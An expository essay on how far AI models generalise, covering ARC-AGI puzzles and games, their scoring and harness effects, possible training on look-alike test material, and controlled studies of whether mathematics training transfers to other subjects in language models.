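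Chollet also distinguished levels of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, as a spam filter does with a new email. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, even in situations nobody planned for, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. These levels resemble the scale from near to far transfer. Chollet added that a task can be new to a system without being new to its developer, who can prepare the system if they know what kind of test is coming.

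### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and the other from after it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours. Here is an invented puzzle with only one row per grid, written as a language model would receive it, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black.

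| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 0 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 5 0 0 0 5 0 | 5 5 5 5 5 0 |
| Test | 0 0 2 0 0 2 | ? |

The rule is to fill the gap between two cells of the same colour, so the answer is 0 0 2 2 2 2. Solving the puzzle requires only simple ideas about objects and space, which Chollet calls core knowledge. A solver who has never seen this rule has only two examples to learn it from.

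### How the puzzles became familiar

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs yearly contests on the puzzles. Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 5 minutes on average to solve a version 2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. In the table below, the scores from the 2020, 2024 and 2025 contests are for secret puzzles and come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

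| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest | 1 | Search through combinations of hand-written operations | about 20% |
| 2024 contest | 1 | Model briefly trained on each puzzle's own examples | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| 2025 contest | 2 | Small model trained on generated puzzles | 24% |
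| December 2025 | 2 | Commercial systems | 37.6% and 54% |
| 2026 contest | 2 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% |

Chollet announced o3's scores himself and called them a breakthrough, although OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. The December 2025 scores, from ARC Prize (2025), are not directly comparable with the contest scores because contestants must use much less computing power. The winner of the 2025 contest spent only about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports, so it could not have looked anything up.

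The model could still have been solving familiar kinds of puzzle. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers with a program, train it on the correct solutions, and repeat. This can produce millions of puzzles, many of which may be very similar to puzzles in the secret test even if none is identical.

As an invented example, suppose there are 50 basic operations, such as filling a gap or rotating a shape, and each puzzle applies two of them in order. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations, so a million random practice puzzles would include each one about 400 times. With three operations there are 125,000 combinations, and each would come up about 8 times. With four there are 6.25 million, and most would never come up. Combining more operations therefore makes a secret puzzle less familiar, but a model trained on the million puzzles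 would still have practised every pair of operations in it, which Thorndike would have called identical elements.

The foundation believes that developers of leading models trained on many such puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. Its main published evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The testers gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each digit stood for. The model still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its written reasoning, and these are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

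Gemini 3 is very unlikely to have got both colours right by chance, so its training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material. But the public puzzles and their colours had been online for years. The correct colours show that the model recognised the format, and are much weaker evidence that it was trained on a dense collection of generated puzzles. A better test would change the codes, for example by swapping the digits for green and black throughout a puzzle. The rule would stay the same, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the model relied on training with the usual codes.

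There is better evidence that practice on puzzles can raise scores without much general ability. The model that won in 2025 had only 4 billion parameters and relied heavily on generated puzzles. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, scored 35.69% on version 2. That beat the previous year's winner, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

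### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. In an invented example, one key might move a white square, touching a purple bar might rotate a shape elsewhere on the screen, and the level might end when the shape matches an outline in the corner.

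The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Each move is a separate turn, so fast reactions don't help.

The designers also tried to stop systems from winning by luck. The best entry in a small 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the picture and trying a great many of them. For the full version, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and required that these players never beat a level after the first.

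To keep the test unfamiliar, the foundation published only 25 games and made the other 110 harder, with mostly different mechanics. Of the 110, 55 are semi-private. Testers use them to evaluate commercial models, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers and carries a small risk of a leak. The contest uses the other 55, which are fully private.

As a practical test of whether two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

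This is a much weaker test than it sounds. Suppose two games each have a 200-line solution, and 180 of those lines are the same. A program for both games needs the 180 shared lines plus 20 more for each game, or 220 lines. That is 45% shorter than the 400 lines for separate solutions, so the games pass as different even though they share nine-tenths of their solutions. When both solutions are already as short as possible, a pair can fail the test only if one game's solution also solves the other with nothing added.

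The test therefore detects near-duplicates but does not show that the games require different skills. It also compares the games only with one another. The designers relied on their own judgment to avoid resembling existing video games, which are far more likely to be in a model's training data.

### How the score works

Version 3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. For each level, the testers rank the people who completed it on their first attempt by how few actions they used, and take the person in the middle as the baseline. If the baseline is $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the AI system takes $a_l$, the level score is

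$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns $(1/2)^2$, or 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, a system that completes the first $k$ scores

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\cdots+k}{1+2+\cdots+n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{1+2+\cdots+n}\right).$$

If a system completes the first four of a game's five levels at exactly the human baseline, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 10/15, or 66.7%, on that game. The total score is the average over all games.

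The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. However, the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's current scoring rules also limit a level's score to 1.15. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the cap was 1.0 until 14 April 2026. Before then, the baseline was the second-best person instead of the middle one.

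The cap lets a fast level make up for a slow one, so a system can get a perfect total without matching the human baseline on every level. A system that earns 1.15 on the first four levels of a five-level game has 11.5 of the 15 points it needs, so it has to score only 0.7 on the last level. It could take about 20% more actions than the baseline on that level and still get 100% for the game, or 68% more under the printed formula.

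An intermediate total is harder to interpret. A score of 63% could come from a system that completes every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that plays 63% of the games perfectly and fails the rest completely. The first system seems more general because it can complete every game. ARC Prize publishes only the totals for private games, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes, so outsiders can't tell which kind of system earned the score.

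### What people score

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1% at launch. These percentages measure different things. The human figure requires only that at least two out of about ten people solved each game, and the baseline for scoring a level comes only from people who completed it. *momom2's shortform*, a discussion forum post, complains that a scoring system like this guarantees a high human score and heavily punishes anything below it.

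The objection is partly right. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games. Its figures add up to 145 attempts, or 42%, in which the person completed the whole game. All 10 people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, and the average on the harder private games is probably lower.

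But the scoring does not explain the models' low results in March 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The testers stop a system once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that completed every level as slowly as allowed would still score 1/25, or 4%. The first level of a six-level game counts for 1/21 of the game, so a model would get about 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human speed, in one game out of ten. The models made little progress in the games, although some might have learned them eventually if they had been allowed more actions.

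### One model with two scores

By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in one set of tests and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and passes on its actions.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

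OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of deleting its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each helped.

ARC Prize then tested Astra with its own standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, a second harness that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows those results with earlier and later ones. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are from Faisal's report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

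| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, with which Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in about two months.

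Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter. Astra scored 98.4% on medium effort and 99.9% on high, and Constantin reports that it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% on medium effort to 62.7% on maximum. This is probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, which takes a lot of reasoning, while one that keeps it can continue from where it left off. The adapter was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

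### Whether memory belongs to the system

ARC Prize has good reasons to be wary of harnesses. Designers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. Using the same simple harness for every model prevents this. The foundation also argues that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help with each new kind of task.

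It supports this with an experiment on harnesses. Researchers built the harnesses while working on three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the other public games. On a version of one game, tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success on the games a harness was designed for does not carry over to new games.

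The example only weakly supports that conclusion. tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the 97.1% score shows a harness helping with a game its designers had not seen. The other game, bp35, was also much harder for people. Only 2 of 14 testers solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The benefit was uneven, which may have been because bp35 was too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness.

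The Duke harness mainly let the model search its own past actions by writing code. Like OpenAI's two settings, it improved the model's memory. Remembering is an auxiliary demand here, and the human testers did not face it in the same way because they kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter therefore makes the comparison with people fairer in this respect. It contains nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products.

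Other harnesses supply a strategy as well. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This is a sensible way to learn any game, but people chose it for the model, so it resembles the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment. The 99% figure is also generous because it covers only the public games, and the team reran the games with low scores and kept the better result.

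Memory should therefore count as part of the system if the system has it on every task and it holds only what the system itself put there. A strategy that someone else wrote for the test should not count. By that standard, 99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra learns games when people use it as OpenAI intends.

The standard harness still measures something useful, because a model that can carry forward only its own notes has to decide what it will need later and write it down clearly. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, perhaps because it reasons better about games, keeps better notes, or both. Separating these explanations would take a third set of tests that gives every model a complete record of its past moves.

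### From new games to general reasoning

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It had no instructions, and the designers had made the games unlike the public ones. A system that could only repeat solutions from its training would fail almost completely, so the result is strong evidence that Astra can work out new rules from little experience.

It is also evidence against a claim the foundation made when it launched the test in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model's ability to reason is tied to what it knows about a subject, whereas a person's is not. The games were meant to require hardly any knowledge, yet within six months a model was adapting to them more efficiently than most of the people who had tried them.

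ARC Prize found that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to keep track of them. One note recorded the level, the direction a central part was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. With the standard harness, such notes are the main thing a model carries from one turn to the next, so accurate rules in them can directly help it choose its moves. However, the notes are not always a reliable record of how a model reaches its decisions.

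In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI systems need explicit models of the world, called the result impressive and welcomed the symbolic notes. He did not accept the score as proof of general intelligence. He thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users still found faults in the later model after its perfect score. User complaints are weak evidence about reasoning, but they are a reminder that the games cover few of the things people want from such a system.

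A leak seems unlikely to explain the scores. Testers had sent the semi-private games to OpenAI's servers when they evaluated its earlier models, so the company could have kept them, but there is no sign that it did. The contest is a useful check because its systems run offline and are tested on the fully private games. Tufa Labs, a research company, won it with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which uses an openly available model and runs on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It scored 75.56 on the leaderboard that teams can see during the contest, without training on the test games. High scores are therefore possible without a leak. But Frieder built this system for the contest, with full knowledge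 of the format, so its score is weaker evidence of generality than the same score from a model that nobody had prepared for the contest.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. All 135 games use a grid, a few keys and a sequence of levels that build on each other. After March, any developer could have generated thousands of games in this format and trained a model on them, as they could with the puzzles. The model would learn habits that help with all the games, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. Outsiders can't check whether Astra had this practice. We would expect a jump like the one from 7.8% to 62.7% after either a large gain in general reasoning or a few months of well-chosen practice.

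Even then, the skill would be fairly broad. A model that has practised on generated games still has to work out the rules of each private game, and doing that in fewer moves than most people takes more than recognising a familiar puzzle. We still wouldn't know whether the skill extends beyond small grids with a definite way to win. Researchers could test this by describing the same games in words, or by giving the model an unfamiliar machine or piece of laboratory software with no manual and no signal when it succeeds.

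The score also leaves out most of Chollet's definition, because it counts actions in the game but not thinking, cost or what the model learned beforehand. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games once, while the human testers received something like $15 to $25 for each game they tried. More importantly, Chollet's formula divides by experience, and Astra's pretraining covered far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A score of 100% shows that a system learns new games efficiently after all that preparation, but not that it needed as little experience as a person to become good at learning games.

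The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that leading models had nearly mastered the grid puzzles by March 2026. Yet they scored under 1% on the games. Later experiments with harnesses make it less clear that this was a failure to transfer ability from puzzles to games, as it seemed at the time, since Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game without any change to the model. The models probably had some of the ability in March but couldn't show it because the harness made them lose earlier information.

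The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its format will briefly be new to both developers and their models. The most informative scores will come from models that finished training before the format became public and that are tested with whatever memory they normally have.

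## Models trained on mathematics: does the gain reach other subjects?

Outsiders can't check what GPT-6 Astra was trained on, but researchers who train a model themselves have to guess less about its training. They can copy a model, train one copy on mathematics and another on something else, and test both copies and the original on mathematics and on other subjects. This is the closest AI research comes to Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments on people.

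In some respects this design is better than any experiment psychologists can run. The researchers start with identical copies of a model, they know every problem they added and the order they added them in, and testing the model doesn't change it. But they don't have the same record of the pretraining.

### The transfer ratio

One way to summarise such an experiment is to divide the gain on untrained tasks by the gain on trained ones:

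$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on untrained tasks}}{\text{gain on trained tasks}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the untrained tasks improved as much as the trained ones, 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means training made the model worse at the untrained tasks. In this invented example, the active control is a second copy of the model, trained on translation.

| Invented scores | Mathematics | Legal problems |
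|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 50% |
| Copy trained on mathematics | 60% | 56% |
| Control copy trained on translation | 44% | 54% |

The mathematics copy has a transfer ratio of 6/20, or 0.30, compared with the original. But the control copy also gained 4 points on each test, and subtracting those gains lowers the ratio to 2/16, or about 0.13.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used a similar control. Training on logic problems had raised a model's scores on eight other benchmarks. The researchers then repeated the training with the same problems, but rewarded only the format of the answer or gave rewards at random. The average on the eight benchmarks, originally 49.39%, fell by 0.03 points with format rewards and by 1.33 points with random rewards. The gains therefore depended on rewarding correct answers, not just on more training or a familiar format.

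A low ratio shows that the model learned something narrow from a particular kind of training. The model may still have been capable of general reasoning beforehand, just as people have general intelligence even though dual n-back training fails to raise it.

### Rewarding answers or imitating solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gain did not carry over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in size, data and starting point.

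To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same roughly 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives averages over four tests of each kind. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning, and the last column covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

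| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper reports an average of 60.0%, but the four individual scores average 51.0%. On other reasoning tasks, the transfer ratio is 0.80 with reinforcement learning and 0.69 with imitation. On non-reasoning tasks, it is 0.29 with reinforcement learning and −1.11 with imitation, so the copy trained by imitation lost more points on those tasks than it gained in mathematics.

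Most of the transfer to other reasoning comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same original model. That model could evidently plan much better than 10.7% suggests. It probably lost marks in the first study because of how the testers posed the questions or read the answers. Without ACPBench, the ratio for other reasoning falls to 0.36 with reinforcement learning and 0.04 with imitation. The gain from reinforcement learning still transfers, but less than half as well as it first appeared to.

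Huan and colleagues' own index uses percentage gains over the original score instead of points. Its highest value in the controlled comparison, 741.5%, is for a second imitating copy that learned from shorter solutions. That copy gained less than 5 points in mathematics and got worse on two of the four other reasoning tests. The index is high because the mathematics gain it divides by is small and the ACPBench gain is very large. A ratio of gains is hard to interpret unless researchers also report both gains.

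Training by imitation seems to change a model's habits well beyond mathematics. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write a resignation email. In 14 places, the copy trained by reinforcement learning chose a word, or part of one, that the original model would have ranked differently. A copy trained by imitation did so in 158, often with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which are common in long mathematical solutions but of little use in an email.

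### The same problems with a different model

Cheng and colleagues reused the mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows some of their results with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
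| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Qwen gained an average of 12 points on four mathematics tests and 2.7 points on eight tests of programming, knowledge and planning, or about 0.23 points for each point gained in mathematics. Gemma's average on those eight tests hardly changed, but Gemma gained only about 2 points in mathematics. It had little gain to transfer, so its results are weaker evidence about transfer than Qwen's.

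The copies of both models trained by imitation did much worse outside mathematics, and both scored 0.0% on one science test. They are unlikely to have forgotten all their science. The test allowed only 4,096 tokens, so a model that has learned to write very long solutions may run out of room before it answers.

Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training. The original Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained copy used 2.66. On one programming problem, the original used three methods in its 16 attempts, while the trained copy used the same one every time. On this account, mathematics training helps in subjects that need the strategies it favours and hurts in those that need the strategies it suppresses, which would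 explain why the results are so uneven.

They also found that 12.7% of the trained copy's solutions used a strategy absent from the original's 16 attempts at the same question. This is only weak evidence that training taught new strategies, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time would still have a $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%, chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

### What the two subjects have to share

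Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions from other fields. Training on mathematics helped with programming, and training on programming helped with mathematics, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the other fields helped with both mathematics and programming. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with the versions they came from. On average, the models had gained 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

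Other studies also found that transfer can be lopsided, though the subject that transfers best is not always the same. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum scores for models trained in one of four domains. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed minimum in all three other domains, by up to 25.9 points. Training on SQL, a database query language, lowered it by 4 points in mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on open-ended conversation greatly improved reasoning and programming, but training on problems with checkable answers helped conversation much less.

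"Mathematics" and "programming" may be the wrong categories for measuring transfer. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, 2026) separated the topic of a problem from the method that solves it. They wrote problems on two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), and solved them by two methods. One method looks for a quantity that stays the same throughout a process, and the other counts the same collection in two ways.

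When the test was probability problems that need the first method, one copy of the model trained on combinatorics problems that need the same method, and another trained on probability problems that need the second method. Each of the four combinations of topic and method was the test once, so each set of training problems served once as the match in method and once as the match in topic. A better-written set would therefore not favour either kind of match overall.

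Across five models, training on problems that shared a method with the test problems beat training on problems that shared a topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and beat training on problems that shared neither by 14.3 points. The problems that shared a topic were nevertheless more similar in wording. By contrast, students who had learned about the tumour problem made the connection far more readily when the new problem also involved a beam. The models had no earlier problem to recall in the same sense, because training had already changed how they solved problems in general.

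The result fits Thorndike's theory if the shared elements are methods. It also shows transfer between topics that look different, but a method for solving mathematics problems is much narrower than a skill that also works in law.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

Even within mathematics, a new problem can differ from the training problems in several ways. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated three of them.

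| Change | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harder version | Count certain rectangles inside an octagon | Count them inside a dodecagon |
| Combination of skills | Find the highest common factor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials |
| New approach | Count five-letter words by listing cases | Count words of any length by counting all of them and subtracting the impossible ones |

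After reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often improved on harder versions of those problems too. On one kind of logic puzzle, it gained 61 points at the difficulty it had trained on and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But the model solved only 3% of highest-common-factor problems at the fifth level of difficulty after training on the first four, the same as before training.

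Combining skills was harder for the model. Training often raised its score above 69% on each skill separately. If it solves 69% of each kind, makes independent mistakes and can combine the skills, it should solve about 48% of the problems that need both. But on most combined problems its score rose little or not at all, and the two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. These problems may be harder partly because they need more than the two skills. Someone who can find common factors of numbers and roots of polynomials still has to work out what a common factor of two polynomials would be.

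When the problem needed a new approach, the model often scored 0% even after training. In one case, training raised the model's score on familiar problems about the rank of a matrix by 56 points but cut its score from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a different approach. The programmers in Anderson's experiments similarly kept using their first method when another would have suited the new language better.

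Sun and colleagues contrast these failures with the way mathematicians combine ideas, and give Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example. That is a very high standard, given that most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to transfer a single idea from one story without a hint.

### Small models with simple rules

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. The models learned to apply two operations to strings of letters, writing out the intermediate step. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

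Zhao and colleagues found that models got 100% of the answers right for pairs of operations they had been trained on. When the models had been trained on three of the four possible pairs, they got 0.01% right on the fourth. When the test included an operation that was not in the training data, they got 0%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning becomes a "brittle mirage" outside the training data.

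The 0% is weak evidence for this, because nobody could carry out an operation after seeing only its label. The 0.01% is stronger evidence, since the models had practised both operations. Still, with only three pairs to learn, a model can get a perfect score in training by memorising each pair, without learning a general way of combining operations. The models learned the new kind quickly once examples of it made up just 0.015% of the data. An experiment with hundreds of operations would be a fairer test of whether models can learn to combine them.

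Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small pretrained models on families of coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. A program generated many puzzles for each family, all with the same rule. The researchers then tested the models on new puzzles from the same families and on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. In a separate experiment, they kept the same rules and changed only the grid size.

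| Model | Familiar families | ARC-AGI | Trained and tested on small grids | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained and tested on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 3.5% | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 2.75% | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 2.0% | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% |

The ARC-AGI scores are each model's best at any point in training, so typical scores were even lower. But Nishat and colleagues warn that the ARC-AGI puzzles are harder as well as less familiar, and that the study "does not establish the absence of abstract reasoning".

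Changing the grid size is a cleaner test because the rule stays the same. Models trained on large grids did reasonably well on them, so large grids were not simply too hard. However, the other models may have failed because of occasional copying errors rather than poor reasoning, since an answer counts only if every cell is right. A model that gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, independently, will complete a 10 by 10 grid 61% of the time but a 20 by 20 grid only 13%. Training on large grids may mostly teach a model to copy long grids accurately.

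The researchers also had the models write a program for the rule instead of drawing the finished grid. On familiar families, this raised Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 33.7% to 59.0%, which suggests that the model could work out some rules that it couldn't apply cell by cell.

### Larger models and the subjects they already know

All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may transfer more. Results can change greatly between one model and a later one. GPT-4 solved about a fifth of the letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them. Still, some evidence suggests that size matters less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in all their models, and again when they fine-tuned pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain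 Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one subject at a time, and the pattern of transfer was much the same at both sizes. But 32 billion parameters is still small by current standards, and these experiments can't show whether the pattern holds for a system like Astra.

Their results also bear on a more serious objection, that pretraining may already have covered the "untrained" subjects. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the model was trained on a different subject. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on them directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point out that the first three subjects are common in pretraining data and the others are rarer. Training on one subject may therefore help a model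 use what it learned about another in pretraining, without helping with subjects that pretraining barely covered. Differences in format between the subjects could also explain some of the pattern.

Two studies fit the explanation that further training can help a model use what it learned in pretraining. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), researchers gave a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model further training only on logic puzzles. The share of hard olympiad-style mathematics problems that it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The model had learned no mathematics from the puzzles, but it had presumably seen plenty in pretraining. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training on long office tasks improved a model's software engineering, although the training included no software tasks. The paper suggests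 that the model became more reliable at using knowledge from pretraining.

If so, the gain is still transfer. Practice at mathematics or puzzles would not help with the other if the two relied on entirely separate skills, so they must share something, perhaps a habit of checking each step or of trying another approach after a failure. The gain is evidence of a skill shared among subjects the model already knows, but it doesn't show how the model would do in a subject that is new to it.

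Researchers could test whether better recall of pretraining explains a gain in other subjects by inventing a subject after pretraining has ended, such as the legal code of a fictional country. They would give the code to a copy of the model trained on mathematics and to a control copy, check that both can state its rules, and then ask them to decide complicated cases. If the mathematics copy decided more cases correctly, better recall of pretraining could not easily explain the difference, because neither copy could have seen the code before.

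## Arithmetic inside a language model: one procedure or many rules of thumb

Test scores alone can't show whether one shared process produces a model's successes. Training experiments suggest that some subjects share something, but they don't reveal what it is. To find out, researchers have to look at how a model gets its answers. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where they know the correct procedures and can easily write thousands of similar problems.

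### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation. Activations change with the prompt, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

A probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict some property of a problem from the model's activations. In an intervention, researchers change some of the activations while the model is running and see what happens to its answer.

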